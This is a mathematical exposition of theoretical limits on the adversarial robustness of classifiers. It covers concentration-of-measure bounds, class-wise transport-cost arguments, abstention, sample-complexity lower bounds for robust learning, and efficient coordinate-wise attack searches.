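Harper's theorem covers only fair bits, but the proof by Mahloujifar and colleagues uses only the distribution's concentration function α(b). It applies the two-stage argument from the previous section to the error region. The first expansion must cover more than half of all inputs. Otherwise, expanding the inputs still out of reach by the same distance would reach the error region, which is a contradiction. The second expansion covers almost all of the rest.

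For a classifier with 1% error on inputs with 784 independent coordinates, Talagrand's inequality shows that the concentration function α(65) is below 1%. Changing up to 65 coordinates therefore raises the adversarial risk above 50%, and changing up to 130 raises it above 99%.

The total of 130 is worse than the bound of 85 from applying Talagrand's inequality directly to the error region. The loss at 784 coordinates comes from using an estimate of α instead of its true value, not from expanding in two steps. For 100 fair bits, the exact concentration function gives 12 flips for each step, and their total of 24 matches the exact growth of the Hamming ball. The two-step proof has the advantage of working for any distribution and distance with a known bound on α.

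The same argument works if the error region is replaced with any other set of unwanted inputs, such as those that receive one particular label. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this to bound targeted attacks, in which the adversary wants a specific wrong answer. If the classifier gives that answer on 1% of inputs, an adversary with the same budgets can change almost every input into one that receives it.

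An adversary's budget can also be measured as the average number of changes over all inputs. An adversary who wants to reach a certain error rate can leave the hardest inputs alone. In the 100-bit example, where the classifier is wrong on strings with at most 38 ones, raising the error to 54% takes up to 12 flips on a single input, but an average of only 4.5 over all inputs, including those left alone.

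### Lévy families and the size of the budget

A Lévy family is a sequence of distributions, usually one for each n, whose concentration strengthens as n grows. To compare different values of n, mathematicians rescale distances so that typical points stay roughly 1 apart. In a normal Lévy family, the concentration function at a rescaled distance s is at most

k₁e^(−k₂s²n),

where k₁ and k₂ do not depend on n. For Hamming distance, s is the fraction of coordinates changed, b/n. Talagrand's inequality then gives k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1 for every product distribution.

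Mahloujifar and colleagues list several other examples, including the sphere, Gaussian distributions, the solid ball and the rotations of n-dimensional space. They also list the cube of greyscale images with independent, uniformly distributed pixels, under two distances. Euclidean distance gives bounds on attacks that may alter every pixel slightly, and Hamming distance gives bounds on sparse attacks.

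To keep k₁e^(−k₂s²n) fixed as n grows, s must shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The budget of sn changes then grows in proportion to √n, so it becomes a smaller fraction of n.

If an adversary can change only a fixed number of coordinates, the guaranteed adversarial risk falls as inputs get larger. Suppose the adversary can flip ten bits, the bits are fair and the initial error is 1%. The theorem guarantees an adversarial risk of at least about 5% with 784 bits, but only about 1.7% with 10,000. If the budget is instead a fixed percentage of the coordinates, the guaranteed risk rises with input size.

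Mahloujifar and colleagues give a budget for reaching a risk near 1 in a normal Lévy family. Their formula puts the terms for both expansions under one square root, but their proof supports only the sum of two separate square roots, which can be up to 41% larger. The budget grows at the same rate either way. For product distributions, the single square root is still correct because Talagrand's inequality applies directly to small sets.

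### Changing the answer instead of causing an error

The same method bounds prediction changes, even for a classifier that makes no mistakes. Mahloujifar and colleagues assume only that the classifier doesn't give almost every input the same answer. They divide the possible answers into two groups, neither of which is very improbable. With ten equally common digits, for example, each group could contain five digits. Expanding the set of inputs whose answers fall in either group covers almost all inputs, so almost every input is close to both sets. One of the sets has answers that differ from the input's current answer, so moving the input into that set changes the prediction.

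For inputs of n fair bits and two groups of equal probability, about 1.29√n flips are enough to change the answer on 99% of inputs when n is large, which is about 36 flips for 784 bits.

The true labels are also a function of the input, so the result applies to them too. If two true labels are equally common among strings of fair bits, about 1.29√n flips are enough to change the true label of 99% of inputs. The error-region theorem guarantees that 2.34√n flips, almost twice as many, are enough to raise a classifier's error from 1% to 99%. On this kind of data, an adversary with that budget can nearly always change the correct label.

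### The objection that the true label may change

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, argue that a perturbation that changes the true label should not count as adversarial. They reproduce images whose true label changes after an adversary alters a small part of them. In the sparse case, the adversary alters 4.5% of the pixels, which would be about 35 pixels on a 784-pixel digit, well below the bound of 85.

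Their own definition uses a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if three conditions hold:

- The classifier agrees with the reference on the original input.
- The reference gives the altered input the same label as the original.
- The classifier gives the altered input a different label.

The objection is strongest against the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, because both can count a correct answer as a failure, such as when someone turns a 3 into an 8 and the classifier answers "8".

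Suggala and colleagues argue that this explains why some earlier work found a conflict between accuracy and robustness. They prove that no such conflict exists under their definition if the reference has the lowest possible ordinary error, since any classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial error then has the lowest possible ordinary error too. If they drop the requirement that the reference label stay the same, they need to assume a margin condition, which is that with probability 1 no change within the budget alters the reference label. That condition is hard to meet when sparse changes can be of unlimited strength.

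The error-region definition never counts a correct answer as a failure, so it avoids this part of the objection. It does count a failure when someone turns a 3 into an 8 and the classifier still answers "3". The classifier mislabels the new image, but Suggala and colleagues would not call the change adversarial. Which view is better depends on the application. For a system that reads cheques, any misread digit is a problem, whatever the digit was before. But the true label has to stay the same if the claim is that classifiers are fooled by changes people would ignore.

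The difference can be large. Suppose the inputs are fair bits and the true label is the first bit. A classifier is correct except on 2% of the inputs that start with 1, which it labels 0. Its overall error is 1%, so the error-region theorem applies, and 3.04√n flips bring 99% of inputs to an error. But every error starts with 1, so an input that starts with 0 can reach one only if the adversary flips its first bit, which changes its true label. The half of inputs that start with 0 are therefore safe at any budget under the definition of Suggala and colleagues.

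### Applying the argument to one class at a time

A bound that keeps the true label fixed has to start from the distribution of a single class. In the example above, when an input starts with 1, its other n − 1 bits are fair and independent. The classifier is wrong on 2% of these inputs. Expanding the set of misclassified inputs by changing only the other bits covers almost the whole class, and the label remains 1. The classifier makes no errors on inputs that start with 0, so that class has no error set to expand.

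Transport-cost inequalities generalize this argument. The transport cost between two distributions is the smallest average distance between paired samples, over all ways of pairing them. A transport-cost inequality bounds this cost in terms of the relative entropy between the distributions. Marton's inequality, described in the previous section, is an example for Hamming distance.

Suppose the coordinates are independent within a class, and the classifier is wrong on a fraction e of that class. Let F be the inputs of the class that b changes cannot take to an error, and let f be their probability within the class. Every input in F differs from every error in more than b coordinates, so the transport cost between the errors and F exceeds b. By Marton's inequality, moving from the errors to the class as a whole costs at most √(n ln(1/e)/2), and moving from there to F costs at most √(n ln(1/f)/2).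 Therefore

b < √(n ln(1/e)/2) + √(n ln(1/f)/2).

If the budget b is large, the safe fraction f must be small. With an error rate e of 1%, a budget of 3.04√n leaves at most 1% of the class safe. McDiarmid's inequality gave the same bound for the whole distribution, and here it is applied within a class.

To bound the number of changed coordinates, the inequality must use a distance that counts them. A common form uses squared Euclidean distance instead, and it holds for Gaussian distributions, among others. If the standard deviation within a class is at most σ in every direction and the classifier's error on that class is 1%, moving inputs by 6.07σ is enough to make it fail on 99% of the class. But that movement may change every coordinate a little, so it does not limit how many change.

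Converting the result to total absolute change, a common substitute for Hamming distance, doesn't solve the problem. A total change of 5 could mean five pixels that go from black to white, or 500 pixels that each change by 0.01. For bits, the total change equals the number of flips, but the squared-distance inequality fails. Moving a small fraction p of the probability from 0 to 1 gives an average squared distance of p, while the information term in the inequality is only of order p². For sparse attacks, the class-by-class argument therefore needs an inequality for Hamming distance itself, such as Marton's.

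Bits can be independent within each class without being independent over all inputs. Suppose there are two equally common classes of 784-bit strings. Each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.9 in class A and 0.1 in class B. Over all inputs, the bits are far from independent, because knowing a few of them is enough to identify the class and so predict the rest. The class-by-class version of the theorem therefore applies to each class, even though the theorem for product distributions does not apply to the inputs as a whole.

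A typical string has about 706 ones if it comes from class A and about 78 if it comes from class B. If the true label is A whenever more than half of the bits are 1, changing a typical string's true label takes about 314 flips. But when a classifier is wrong on 1% of each class, 99% of the strings in each class are within 85 flips of a string that has the same true label but that the classifier mislabels. These mislabelled strings are adversarial examples even under the definition of Suggala and colleagues, unless the classifier had already mislabelled the original string.

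If the classifier instead makes all its mistakes on strings whose true label is A, failing on 2% of class A, its overall error is still 1%. Then 82 flips are enough to make it fail on 99% of class A. Typical members of class B remain more than 300 flips from any error, so almost half of all inputs are safe at numbers of flips for which, under the bound for product distributions, at most 1% would be safe.

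## Why even a perfect classifier can be vulnerable when classes are spread out

A classifier that makes no mistakes has no error region to expand. Shafahi and colleagues instead expand the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to any class other than the one under study. This set can be small for at most one class, because the classifier has to label every input. Their theorem therefore applies even without any initial error, but it requires each class to be spread over a reasonable share of the input space.

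### The theorem and its proof

Each input is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the grey values of an image, and is therefore a point in the n-dimensional unit cube. Each class has a probability density on the cube, and the density bound U is the highest value of that density. A region of volume v therefore holds at most Uv of the class's probability. The coordinates within a class need not be independent.

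A classifier divides the cube into regions, one per label. Take a class c whose region R has at most half of the volume, and draw a random input from c. Shafahi and colleagues prove that with probability at least

1 − 2U e^(−b²/n),

the classifier either mislabels this input from the start or gives it another label after someone changes at most b coordinates, keeping all values between 0 and 1.

The proof applies Talagrand's inequality to volume instead of to the data. A uniformly random point in the cube has independent coordinates, so the inequality holds however the inputs are distributed. The points outside R have volume at least one half, so the points within b coordinate changes of them fill all of the cube except a volume of at most 2e^(−b²/n). An input from class c is safe only if it lies in this remaining part, which has probability at most 2Ue^(−b²/n) under c.

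Allowing b = √(n ln(2U/δ)) changes is enough to make all but a fraction δ of the class fail. The smallest possible U is 1, which gives 1.18√n changes for half of the class, or 33 changes with 784 coordinates. But a density that never exceeds 1 must equal 1 almost everywhere, so this class is uniform over the cube. A classifier that assigns at most half of the cube's volume to this class already mislabels at least half of the class without any changes, so the theorem adds information only beyond 1.18√n changes.

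An error-free classifier must fit the whole class into R, so U must be at least 2. When U = 2, half of the class can be misclassified by changing at most 1.45√n coordinates, and 99% by changing at most 2.45√n. For n = 784, these limits are 41 and 69 coordinates.

### What failure means for a classifier without errors

The theorem uses what Diochnos and colleagues call the corrupted-instance definition of failure, so a correct answer on the altered input can count as a failure.

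Suppose one class consists of all 784-coordinate images with an average grey value above 0.5, and the other of all images with an average below 0.5, each spread uniformly over its half of the cube. A classifier that computes the average never makes a mistake. Yet for about half of the images, changing six coordinates is enough to move the average across 0.5. In an image below 0.5, for example, the six darkest values can be turned white. The classifier then changes its answer, and the new answer is correct for the changed image.

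If the classes leave part of the cube empty, the altered image may belong to no class. The theorem then shows that the classifier's answer changes, but not whether a person would still give the image its old label.

### Share of the volume and share of the data

The condition that R has at most half of the volume depends on how the classifier divides the cube, not on how common the class is. Two regions cannot both exceed half of the cube, so the theorem covers every class except possibly one, and that one may contain most of the data. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives an extreme example in which 95% of images show dogs, 5% show cats, and a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust.

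*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) states the theorem for any class with a probability of at most one half, but that version is false. For a counterexample, call a coordinate bright if its value is above 0.5. Let class A be the images with fewer than 471 bright coordinates out of 784, and class B the rest. Half of the data comes from each class, spread uniformly within it, and the classifier is always right.

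Class B occupies only about one part in 100 million of the cube, so class A is almost uniform and its U is barely above 1. A typical member of A has 392 bright coordinates and needs 79 changes to fail, and 65 changes are enough for only about 17% of members. The formula does not apply to A. If it did, 65 changes would be enough for 99%. The theorem does apply to class B, and most of its members fail after one or two changes.

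A classifier that assigned the label "B" whenever more than 392 coordinates were bright would protect B better. Typical members of B would withstand 79 changes, but the classifier would mislabel almost half of A.

### When a class occupies little of the cube

For class B, U is about 100 million. The theorem guarantees that half of B fails within 125 changes, for every classifier that gives B at most half of the volume. With U = 2, the number of changes was 41. Multiplying U by 50 million only triples that number because U appears inside a logarithm.

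However, U can grow exponentially with n. Suppose each coordinate of a class varies independently and uniformly, but only over a fraction of the full range from 0 to 1. For 784 coordinates, the theorem gives these budgets:

| Fraction of the range used | U | Half of the class fails within | 99% fails within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2,600 | 86 changes | 102 changes |
| 90% | about 10³⁶ | 257 changes | 263 changes |
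| 50% | about 10²³⁶ | 654 changes | 656 changes |
| 36% | about 10³⁴⁸ | no bound | no bound |

If U = e^(kn) for some fixed k, the budget is roughly √k × n, a fixed share of the coordinates, so it no longer grows like √n. Once k reaches 1, the formula gives a negative probability even when the adversary can change every coordinate. Pal, Vidal and Sulam point out that the theorem can become vacuous in this way for localized distributions, which have most of their probability in a set of very small volume.

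If a coordinate has the same value throughout a class, U is infinite. Treating each of 256 grey levels as a small interval would make U finite, but each constant coordinate would still multiply it by 256. In a class of 784-coordinate images, 142 coordinates that are always black would then be enough to leave no bound at any budget.

### A guarantee for at least one member

Shafahi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that doesn't involve U. It uses the support of a class, which is the set of inputs where its density is positive. Suppose the classifier gives the class less than half of the cube, and the support has volume s. Then at least one member of the class fails within b changes if

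s ≥ e^(−2(b − √(n ln 2/2))²/n),

provided that b is at least √(n ln 2/2). This threshold is about 0.59√n, or 17 changes for 784 coordinates. Below it, the theorem guarantees nothing, however large the support is.

The proof expands the support instead of the region outside R. Once the expansion has more than half of the volume, it no longer fits inside R, so some member of the class must be within b changes of a point with another label. Solving for b gives

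b = √(n ln(1/s)/2) + √(n ln 2/2).

For a classifier without errors, s is less than one half, so b is more than 1.18√n.

This result can apply even when the main theorem gives no useful bound. For example, a class might have 99.99% of its probability concentrated in a tiny region and the rest spread thinly over a third of the cube. U is then enormous, but with 784 coordinates, at least one member of the class still has an adversarial example within 38 coordinate changes. That member may come from the rare 0.01%, so we can infer little about typical inputs from this result.

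The proof uses a sharper form of Talagrand's inequality, which would also improve the main theorem. The budget for making the classifier fail on all but a fraction δ of a class would become √(n ln(U/δ)/2) + √(n ln 2/2). For half of class B, it would drop from 125 changes to 104. The bound would also remain nontrivial until U reached roughly e^(2n) instead of e^n, but the budget would still be proportional to n if U grew exponentially with n.

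### Letting the classifier refuse to answer

Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways to escape their bounds, including letting the classifier answer "don't know". Such a classifier can reserve its labels for small regions of the cube and refuse everywhere else. The adversary can still push images out of their regions, but the classifier now refuses most points outside them, and the nearest wrong label may be too far away to reach. Shafahi and colleagues argue that an adversary who causes refusals still makes the classifier less useful.

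Tramèr (2021) gives a stronger reply in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proving that letting a classifier refuse can at most double the number of changes it withstands. Suppose a classifier that may refuse labels an input correctly, and after any b changes either still gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never refuses and withstands b/2 changes on the same input.

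The new classifier copies the old classifier's label if there is one. Otherwise it searches all inputs within b/2 changes of the one it received for one that the old classifier labels, and uses that label. The search always succeeds because the original input is within b/2 changes. Any input it finds is within b changes of the original, so its label must be correct.

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues applies to the new classifier. If U is 2 for every class of 784-coordinate images, then for all classes except possibly one, 41 changes make the new classifier fail on half of the class. So 82 changes make the refusing classifier fail on half of the class too. For each image in that half, it either mislabels an altered version or else mislabels or refuses the original. The search would take far too long in practice, but the conclusion still holds because the theorem covers classifiers of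 any speed.

On some data sets, refusing to label ambiguous images increases robustness by the full factor of two. Suppose every image in one class has at least 471 bright coordinates out of 784, and every image in the other has at most 313. A classifier with its threshold midway between the classes withstands about 80 changes on a typical image. If it instead refuses to label any image between the two classes, an adversary needs about 160 changes to obtain a wrong label.

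Tramèr also used the result to check 14 published defences that try to detect adversarial examples. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, and later attacks completely broke many of these defences.

Refusing to classify an input helps much more against an adversary who cannot choose the direction of the change. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary who can move a network's internal representation of an input any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace. Without refusals, every classifier has some class against which this adversary succeeds with a probability of nearly one half. The proof again uses the fact that some class has at most half of the volume, in this case the volume of a very large ball.

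Their defence labels a point only if it lies close to a training example, and refuses otherwise. In high dimensions, a random line through one class's data rarely passes close to an example from another class, so the adversary almost always gets a refusal. A sparse adversary, who can choose any coordinates and any new values, doesn't face this obstacle.

### Using fewer coordinates

Shafahi and colleagues suggest that measuring data in fewer dimensions could increase robustness, if this neither raises U substantially nor reduces accuracy. But if the adversary still attacks the full-size image, shrinking it before classification can't make the classifier more robust than the bound allows. A program that shrinks an image and then labels it is itself a classifier of full-size images, so the theorem applies to it.

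The suggestion is more convincing if the adversary can alter only the small image. With U = 2, shrinking the image from 28×28 to 14×14 values lowers the bound for half of a class from 41 changes to 21, but raises the share of coordinates that the adversary may need to change from 5% to 11%.

Shrinking can also change U greatly. If the original values are independent and uniform, the averages of 2×2 blocks cluster around 0.5, where each average has density 2.67. U then rises from 1 to 2.67¹⁹⁶, and the bound for half of the class becomes 195 of the 196 coordinates. In real images, neighbouring values are often similar, so averaging clusters them less.

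### Adding noise to thin data

Images may lie on a surface with no volume inside the cube, which makes U infinite. Shafahi and colleagues propose adding a little uniform random noise to every coordinate, so that the data fill some volume, and then looking for adversarial examples near the noisy images.

With Euclidean distance, the result also applies to the original images. If the noise moves an image by a distance of 2 and the attack moves it by 3, the final image is at most 5 from the original. Under L0, the noise alone changes essentially all n coordinates, so a guarantee of 41 further changes applies only to the noisy image, and the final image may differ from the original in every coordinate.

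A classifier can even be robust on every original image while failing on the noisy ones. Suppose the originals are a finite list of 784-coordinate images, and images from different classes always differ in at least 200 coordinates. A classifier could assign each original's label to every input that differs from it in at most 99 coordinates. No input is that close to originals from two classes, so changing up to 99 coordinates of an original never changes its label. These inputs have zero total volume because each one matches an original in at least 685 coordinates. The noisy images almost never fall among them, so the theorem doesn't limit how robust the classifier can be on the originals.

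The theorem also gives a bound only if the noise is strong enough. If a class consists of a single image and the noise spreads each value over a range of width w, then U is w^(−n), and w must be more than about 0.37, or about 0.15 with the sharper inequality. A class that already varies in many coordinates needs less noise.

### Images with a finite number of pixel values

Each coordinate of a digital image has finitely many possible values, so we can count images instead of measuring volume. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (Dai and Gifford, 2021) uses this approach to prove a bound for any classifier. The bound applies to every label that the classifier gives to at least one image and at most half of all possible images. For any c > 0, all but a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images with such a label can be given a different label by changing at most 2 + c√n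 coordinates.

Dai and Gifford write n for the side length of a square image, so the order-n L0 bound in their abstract grows as the square root of the total number of coordinates or pixels. For a 28×28 grey image, 25 pixel changes remove the label from half of the images that have it, and 47 remove it from 99%. For a 32×32 colour image, reaching 99% takes changes to 92 coordinates or 54 whole pixels. These figures do not depend on how many values each coordinate can take.

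The proof uses a version of Harper's theorem for coordinates with more than two values. Suppose many of the images with a given label would keep that label under any b changes. Then all images within b changes of this robust set would lie in the label's region. But by the theorem, these images would form a set larger than the region, which is impossible.

Dai and Gifford's budget stays the same even for a label that covers only one image in 100 million. They don't need the density bound U because they count all images with the label equally, including those near the edge of its region. Shafahi and colleagues instead draw images from a class's own distribution, which may lie deep inside the region that the classifier assigns to that class.

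Most images counted this way look nothing like natural ones. A classifier could give the label "3" to every image within 100 changes of some photograph of a 3, if no other class came too close. Most of these images would be near the edge of the region and would lose their label after a few changes, as the theorem requires, but every photograph would keep its label through 100 changes. The result therefore does not show that classifiers must fail on natural images, despite the paper's title. A conference version, Dai and Gifford's *Fundamental limits on the robustness of image classifiers*, has a more cautious title and states in its abstract that the label may cover at most half of the image space.

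The square root is the best possible rate for a theorem of this kind. Dai and Gifford prove this with a classifier that adds up all the values in an image and checks whether the total is below half of the maximum. Among grey images with a million coordinates, at least half of those below this threshold keep their label after any 123 coordinate changes. Their general bound shows that if a label covers at most half of all such images, fewer than half of the images with that label can withstand 834 changes.

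Dai and Gifford also apply the bound to people. They imagine someone who looks at every possible image and either labels it or leaves it unlabelled. They assume that at least half of all images stay unlabelled because they look like static. Most labelled images can then lose their label through a number of pixel changes on the order of the image's side length. They connect this with line drawings, which can add a recognisable object to an image by changing few pixels. But this result also counts every labelled image equally, so it does not imply that a person would stop recognising a typical photograph after so few changes.

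## Whether fewer errors or hard computation offer a way out

The square-root bound for product distributions applies to classifiers that make some mistakes, and it shows only that mistakes exist near most inputs. A defender might therefore try to make mistakes extremely rare, or too hard for an adversary to find.

### How rare errors would have to be

McDiarmid's inequality puts a random input at a mean distance of at most √(n ln(1/ε)/2) from the error region. Because ε is inside both a logarithm and a square root, even large cuts in error raise this bound only slightly:

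| Initial error | Bound on mean distance | With 784 coordinates | Budget for 99% of inputs, 784 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.52√n | 42 | 85 |
| 0.1% | 1.86√n | 52 | 95 |
| one in a million | 2.63√n | 74 | 116 |
| one in a billion | 3.22√n | 90 | 133 |

To double the bound on the mean distance, a defender has to cut the error to its fourth power, for example from 1% to one in 100 million. The exact results for fair bits follow the same pattern. In the limit of large n, the number of flips needed to reach an error from half of all inputs rises from about 1.16√n to 2.38√n as the error falls from 1% to one in a million.

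For a defender to achieve a mean distance of a tenth of the coordinates, the bound requires an error of at most e^(−0.02n). That is about 1.5 errors in ten million inputs when there are 784 coordinates, and about 2 in 10²⁷ when there are 3,072.

Confirming even the first of these rates with 95% confidence would take about 20 million fresh test examples with no mistakes. The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on spheres made no mistakes on a test of that size, but a search still found errors close to typical points.

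A tiny error rate also doesn't guarantee a large distance to the nearest error. If a classifier errs only on fair-bit strings that begin with 23 ones, its error rate is about 1.2 in ten million, but a random string is on average only 11.5 bit flips from an error.

### How many examples a robust learner needs

In the standard model of learning, called PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, an algorithm receives random inputs with their true labels and must, with high probability, output a classifier whose error is below a chosen level ε. If the true rule comes from a finite list, a number of examples proportional to 1/ε and to the logarithm of the list's length is enough. For an error of e^(−0.02n), this bound gives many millions of examples at n = 784 coordinates and more than 10²⁶ at n = 3,072.

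Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, prove that no learning algorithm can avoid this kind of growth under the error-region definition of failure. Suppose two possible true rules disagree on so few inputs that m random examples will probably include none of them. The learner then can't tell the rules apart, and under at least one rule its classifier must be wrong on at least half of the inputs where they disagree. Its error is therefore at least of order 1/m, and an adversary can change almost every input into a misclassified one with about √(n ln m) changes.

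For example, take strings of 784 fair bits and a million training examples. Under one rule, the label is "yes" when 26 particular bits are all 1. The other rule also requires a 27th bit to be 1. The rules disagree on one string in 134 million, so there is a 99% chance that the training set contains none of the strings they disagree on. In that case, the classifier's error under one of the rules is at least one in 268 million, and 99% of strings are within 130 flips of a mistake under that rule.

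In general, a learner that withstands b changes needs a number of examples that grows exponentially in b²/n. This holds even if the learner has to withstand those changes on only 10% of inputs and may fail on 49% of training sets. The bound is nontrivial only when b is at least about √n.

Earlier papers that used the corrupted-instance definition reached a milder conclusion, that robust learning needs only polynomially more examples than ordinary learning. But in those papers the learner only has to come close to the best available classifier, which may itself fail often under that definition. Under the error-region definition, the true rule is perfectly robust, but the learner can't identify it from a realistic number of examples.

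More data doesn't help if the adversary can also delete a few training examples. Diochnos and colleagues consider an adversary who removes every example on which two similar rules disagree. For inputs of 784 fair bits, deleting about one example in a million hides the difference between the two rules. Under at least one of them, the adversary can then make the learner's classifier err on 99% of inputs by flipping at most about 118 bits of each, however large the training set.

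### Simple rules that ten flips can defeat

An adversary may need far fewer than the 130 flips in the example above. If the learner picks the wrong one of the two rules, it errs on every string with ones in the 26 positions and a zero in the 27th. A string is on average 13.5 flips from that set.

Gourdeau and colleagues use this structure to prove a stronger result for monotone conjunctions, also under the error-region definition. Their proof uses two conjunctions of 2b bits each, with no bits in common. When the input bits are uniformly random, each conjunction is true on only one in 2^(2b) inputs, so a much smaller training set probably contains only "false" labels under either one. But for about half of all inputs, flipping at most b bits makes the second conjunction true while the first stays false. Any classifier disagrees with one of the two on the altered input, so under at least one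 conjunction it fails on at least about a quarter of inputs.

With b = 10, each conjunction has 20 bits, and a training set of 363,000 examples has at least a 50% chance of containing only "no" labels under both rules. The general bound of Diochnos and colleagues does not cover this case, because ten flips are well below √784, or 28.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) show in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* that, for any κ below 2 and large enough n, a learner that withstands b flips needs at least 2^(κb) examples. This minimum nearly quadruples with each further flip. If b grows faster than log n, the number of examples outgrows every polynomial in n, but their 2019 paper shows that a polynomial number is enough when b grows only in proportion to log n. The threshold for conjunctions is therefore near log n, far below √n.

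This threshold depends heavily on the definition of failure. When the true rule has 20 bits, a classifier that always answers "no" has a corrupted-instance risk of about one in a million at any budget. Under the error-region definition, the same classifier fails on more than half of inputs at ten flips, because the adversary can change the true label to "yes". The result therefore concerns how well a learner tracks the true label as the input changes. It doesn't show that tiny changes fool classifiers while the true label stays the same.

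### What assumptions and questions can buy

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that without assumptions about the distribution, no non-trivial class of rules is robustly learnable from a polynomial number of examples, even if the adversary can flip only one bit and the learner has unlimited computing power. A class is trivial if it contains at most one rule, or two rules that disagree on every input. The proof uses a distribution on which two rules almost always agree, but a single flip can turn a substantial share of inputs into ones on which they differ. Their earlier example with two equal bits uses the same idea.

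Gourdeau and colleagues study robust learning of k-decision lists, which are chains of if–then tests that each involve at most k bits. Robust learning becomes possible against about log n bit flips if similar inputs have similar probabilities, meaning that flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a factor α. Independent fair bits satisfy this with α = 1, and the condition also allows some dependence between bits.

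Their method runs an ordinary learning algorithm with a much stricter error target. It works because the errors of such a list form sets with a simple description, which grow slowly at first when they are rare. For example, a conjunction of 4 log₂ n fair bits holds with probability 1/n⁴. A typical input has zeros in half of those positions, so making the conjunction true takes 2 log₂ n flips, twice a budget of log₂ n.

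The number of examples is polynomial but may be enormous, because the exponent of 1/ε in their bound grows like 8^k(1+α)^(2k²), which is already 16,384 for fair bits and k = 2. They leave open whether every ordinary learner that needs few examples can also withstand log n flips on fair bits. This held for all the classes that researchers had studied by 2022.

A learner that can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses does much better. For a monotone conjunction, it can start with the string of all ones, set one bit at a time to 0, and ask for the true label. The label changes to "no" exactly when that bit belongs to the rule. After n questions the learner knows the rule exactly, so its error region is empty and no number of flips can cause an error.

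Computational hardness can also hinder the defender. Gourdeau and colleagues start with a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, copy every input bit 2b + 1 times, and append the true label as one extra bit. An ordinary learner reads the last bit and never errs. An adversary with b flips can change that bit but not the majority in any block of copies, so a robust classifier exists. Finding it efficiently would require learning the hard rule. The result holds under both the error-region and the corrupted-instance definitions.

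### Why random search near an input fails

The existence theorems give no method for finding an error. There are about 10⁷⁰ ways to choose 42 of 784 positions, far too many to try.

Random guessing is a poor way to find small adversarial perturbations, even when errors are common. Suppose a classifier errs on strings of 10,000 bits that have at most 4,884 ones, which is about 1% of all strings. A typical string has 5,000 ones, so an adversary who knows the rule can flip any 116 of them to cause an error. An adversary who flips 116 random positions succeeds only if all of them are ones, which has a chance of less than one in 10³⁵. A new random string is an error 1% of the time, but it differs from the original in about 5,000 places.

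In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) prove that a wider class of searches fails. They replace the count of ones with a hidden pattern, in which each position has a favourable value that the adversary doesn't know. Half of all strings are errors. An adversary who lists nearby candidates in advance then needs an exponentially long list to succeed reliably.

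An adversary who tests only inputs close enough to be acceptable answers gains nothing by choosing each one based on earlier results. The search ends at the first error, so all earlier tests must have been negative, and the adversary could have assumed those results and written the whole list beforehand. An efficient search therefore has to test some inputs that are too far away to be answers. These limits apply to an adversary who learns only whether each tested input is an error, not to one who can inspect the classifier.

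### A search derived from coin tossing

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, found an efficient search by adapting attacks on coin-tossing protocols. In these protocols, n parties each send a message, and the messages together determine one random bit. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz had shown that an adversary who corrupts about √n parties can almost fully determine the bit. For a classifier, the coordinates of an input correspond to the messages, and the bit indicates whether the classifier gets the input wrong.

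The earlier attack was unsuitable because it took exponential time and could push the bit only towards whichever value turned out to be possible, whereas an adversary attacking a classifier always wants an error. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody instead extended a simpler attack for one-bit messages and let the adversary see each value before deciding whether to replace it.

The adversary goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, the adversary estimates the chance that the input will be an error if all later coordinates take fresh random values. The decision depends on a threshold τ:

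- If some value of the current coordinate would raise this chance by at least τ, the adversary uses the value that raises it most.
- If no value would do so, but the existing value would lower the chance by at least τ, the adversary replaces it with the best value available.
- In all other cases, the adversary leaves the coordinate alone.

The chance starts at ε and is either 0 or 1 after the last coordinate. Each unchanged coordinate moves it by at most about τ, and these movements largely cancel, as in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, so their total is of order τ√n. If τ√n is well below ε, the chance rarely falls to 0, so it usually ends at 1. Each replacement raises the chance by at least τ compared with what would otherwise happen, so about 1/τ replacements are enough on average.

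This argument makes the budget proportional to 1/ε as well as √n. To succeed on all but a fraction δ of inputs, the procedure changes an average of at most (2/ε)√(n ln(2/δ)) coordinates. When ε and δ are both 1%, this bound is 460√n, which is less than n only if the input has more than about 212,000 coordinates. With a million coordinates, the bound is 460,000 changes, compared with 3,040 in the existence theorem. A defender could therefore still hope that a low error rate would protect against efficient attacks.

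### Reaching small error sets

Etesami and colleagues removed most of this gap by measuring relative rather than absolute changes in the chance of an error. Their adversary intervenes when some value would multiply that chance by at least e^λ, or when the existing value would multiply it by e^(−λ) or less. With 784 coordinates and an initial error of 1%, the best λ is about 0.108, so the adversary acts on a relative gain of at least 11% or a relative loss of at least 10%. This rule keeps the chance of an error above 0, whereas the earlier rule could ignore a drop from 1% to 0 because the absolute change was small.

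To count the changes, they track the logarithm of one over the chance. It starts at ln(1/ε) and ends at 0. Each replacement lowers it by at least λ, and randomness in the other values raises it by at most λ²/2 per coordinate on average. If T is the average number of replacements,

λT − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

The best choice of λ gives T ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)), twice McDiarmid's bound on the mean distance. For 784 coordinates, this limits T to 85 changes at an error rate of 1% and 147 at an error rate of one in a million.

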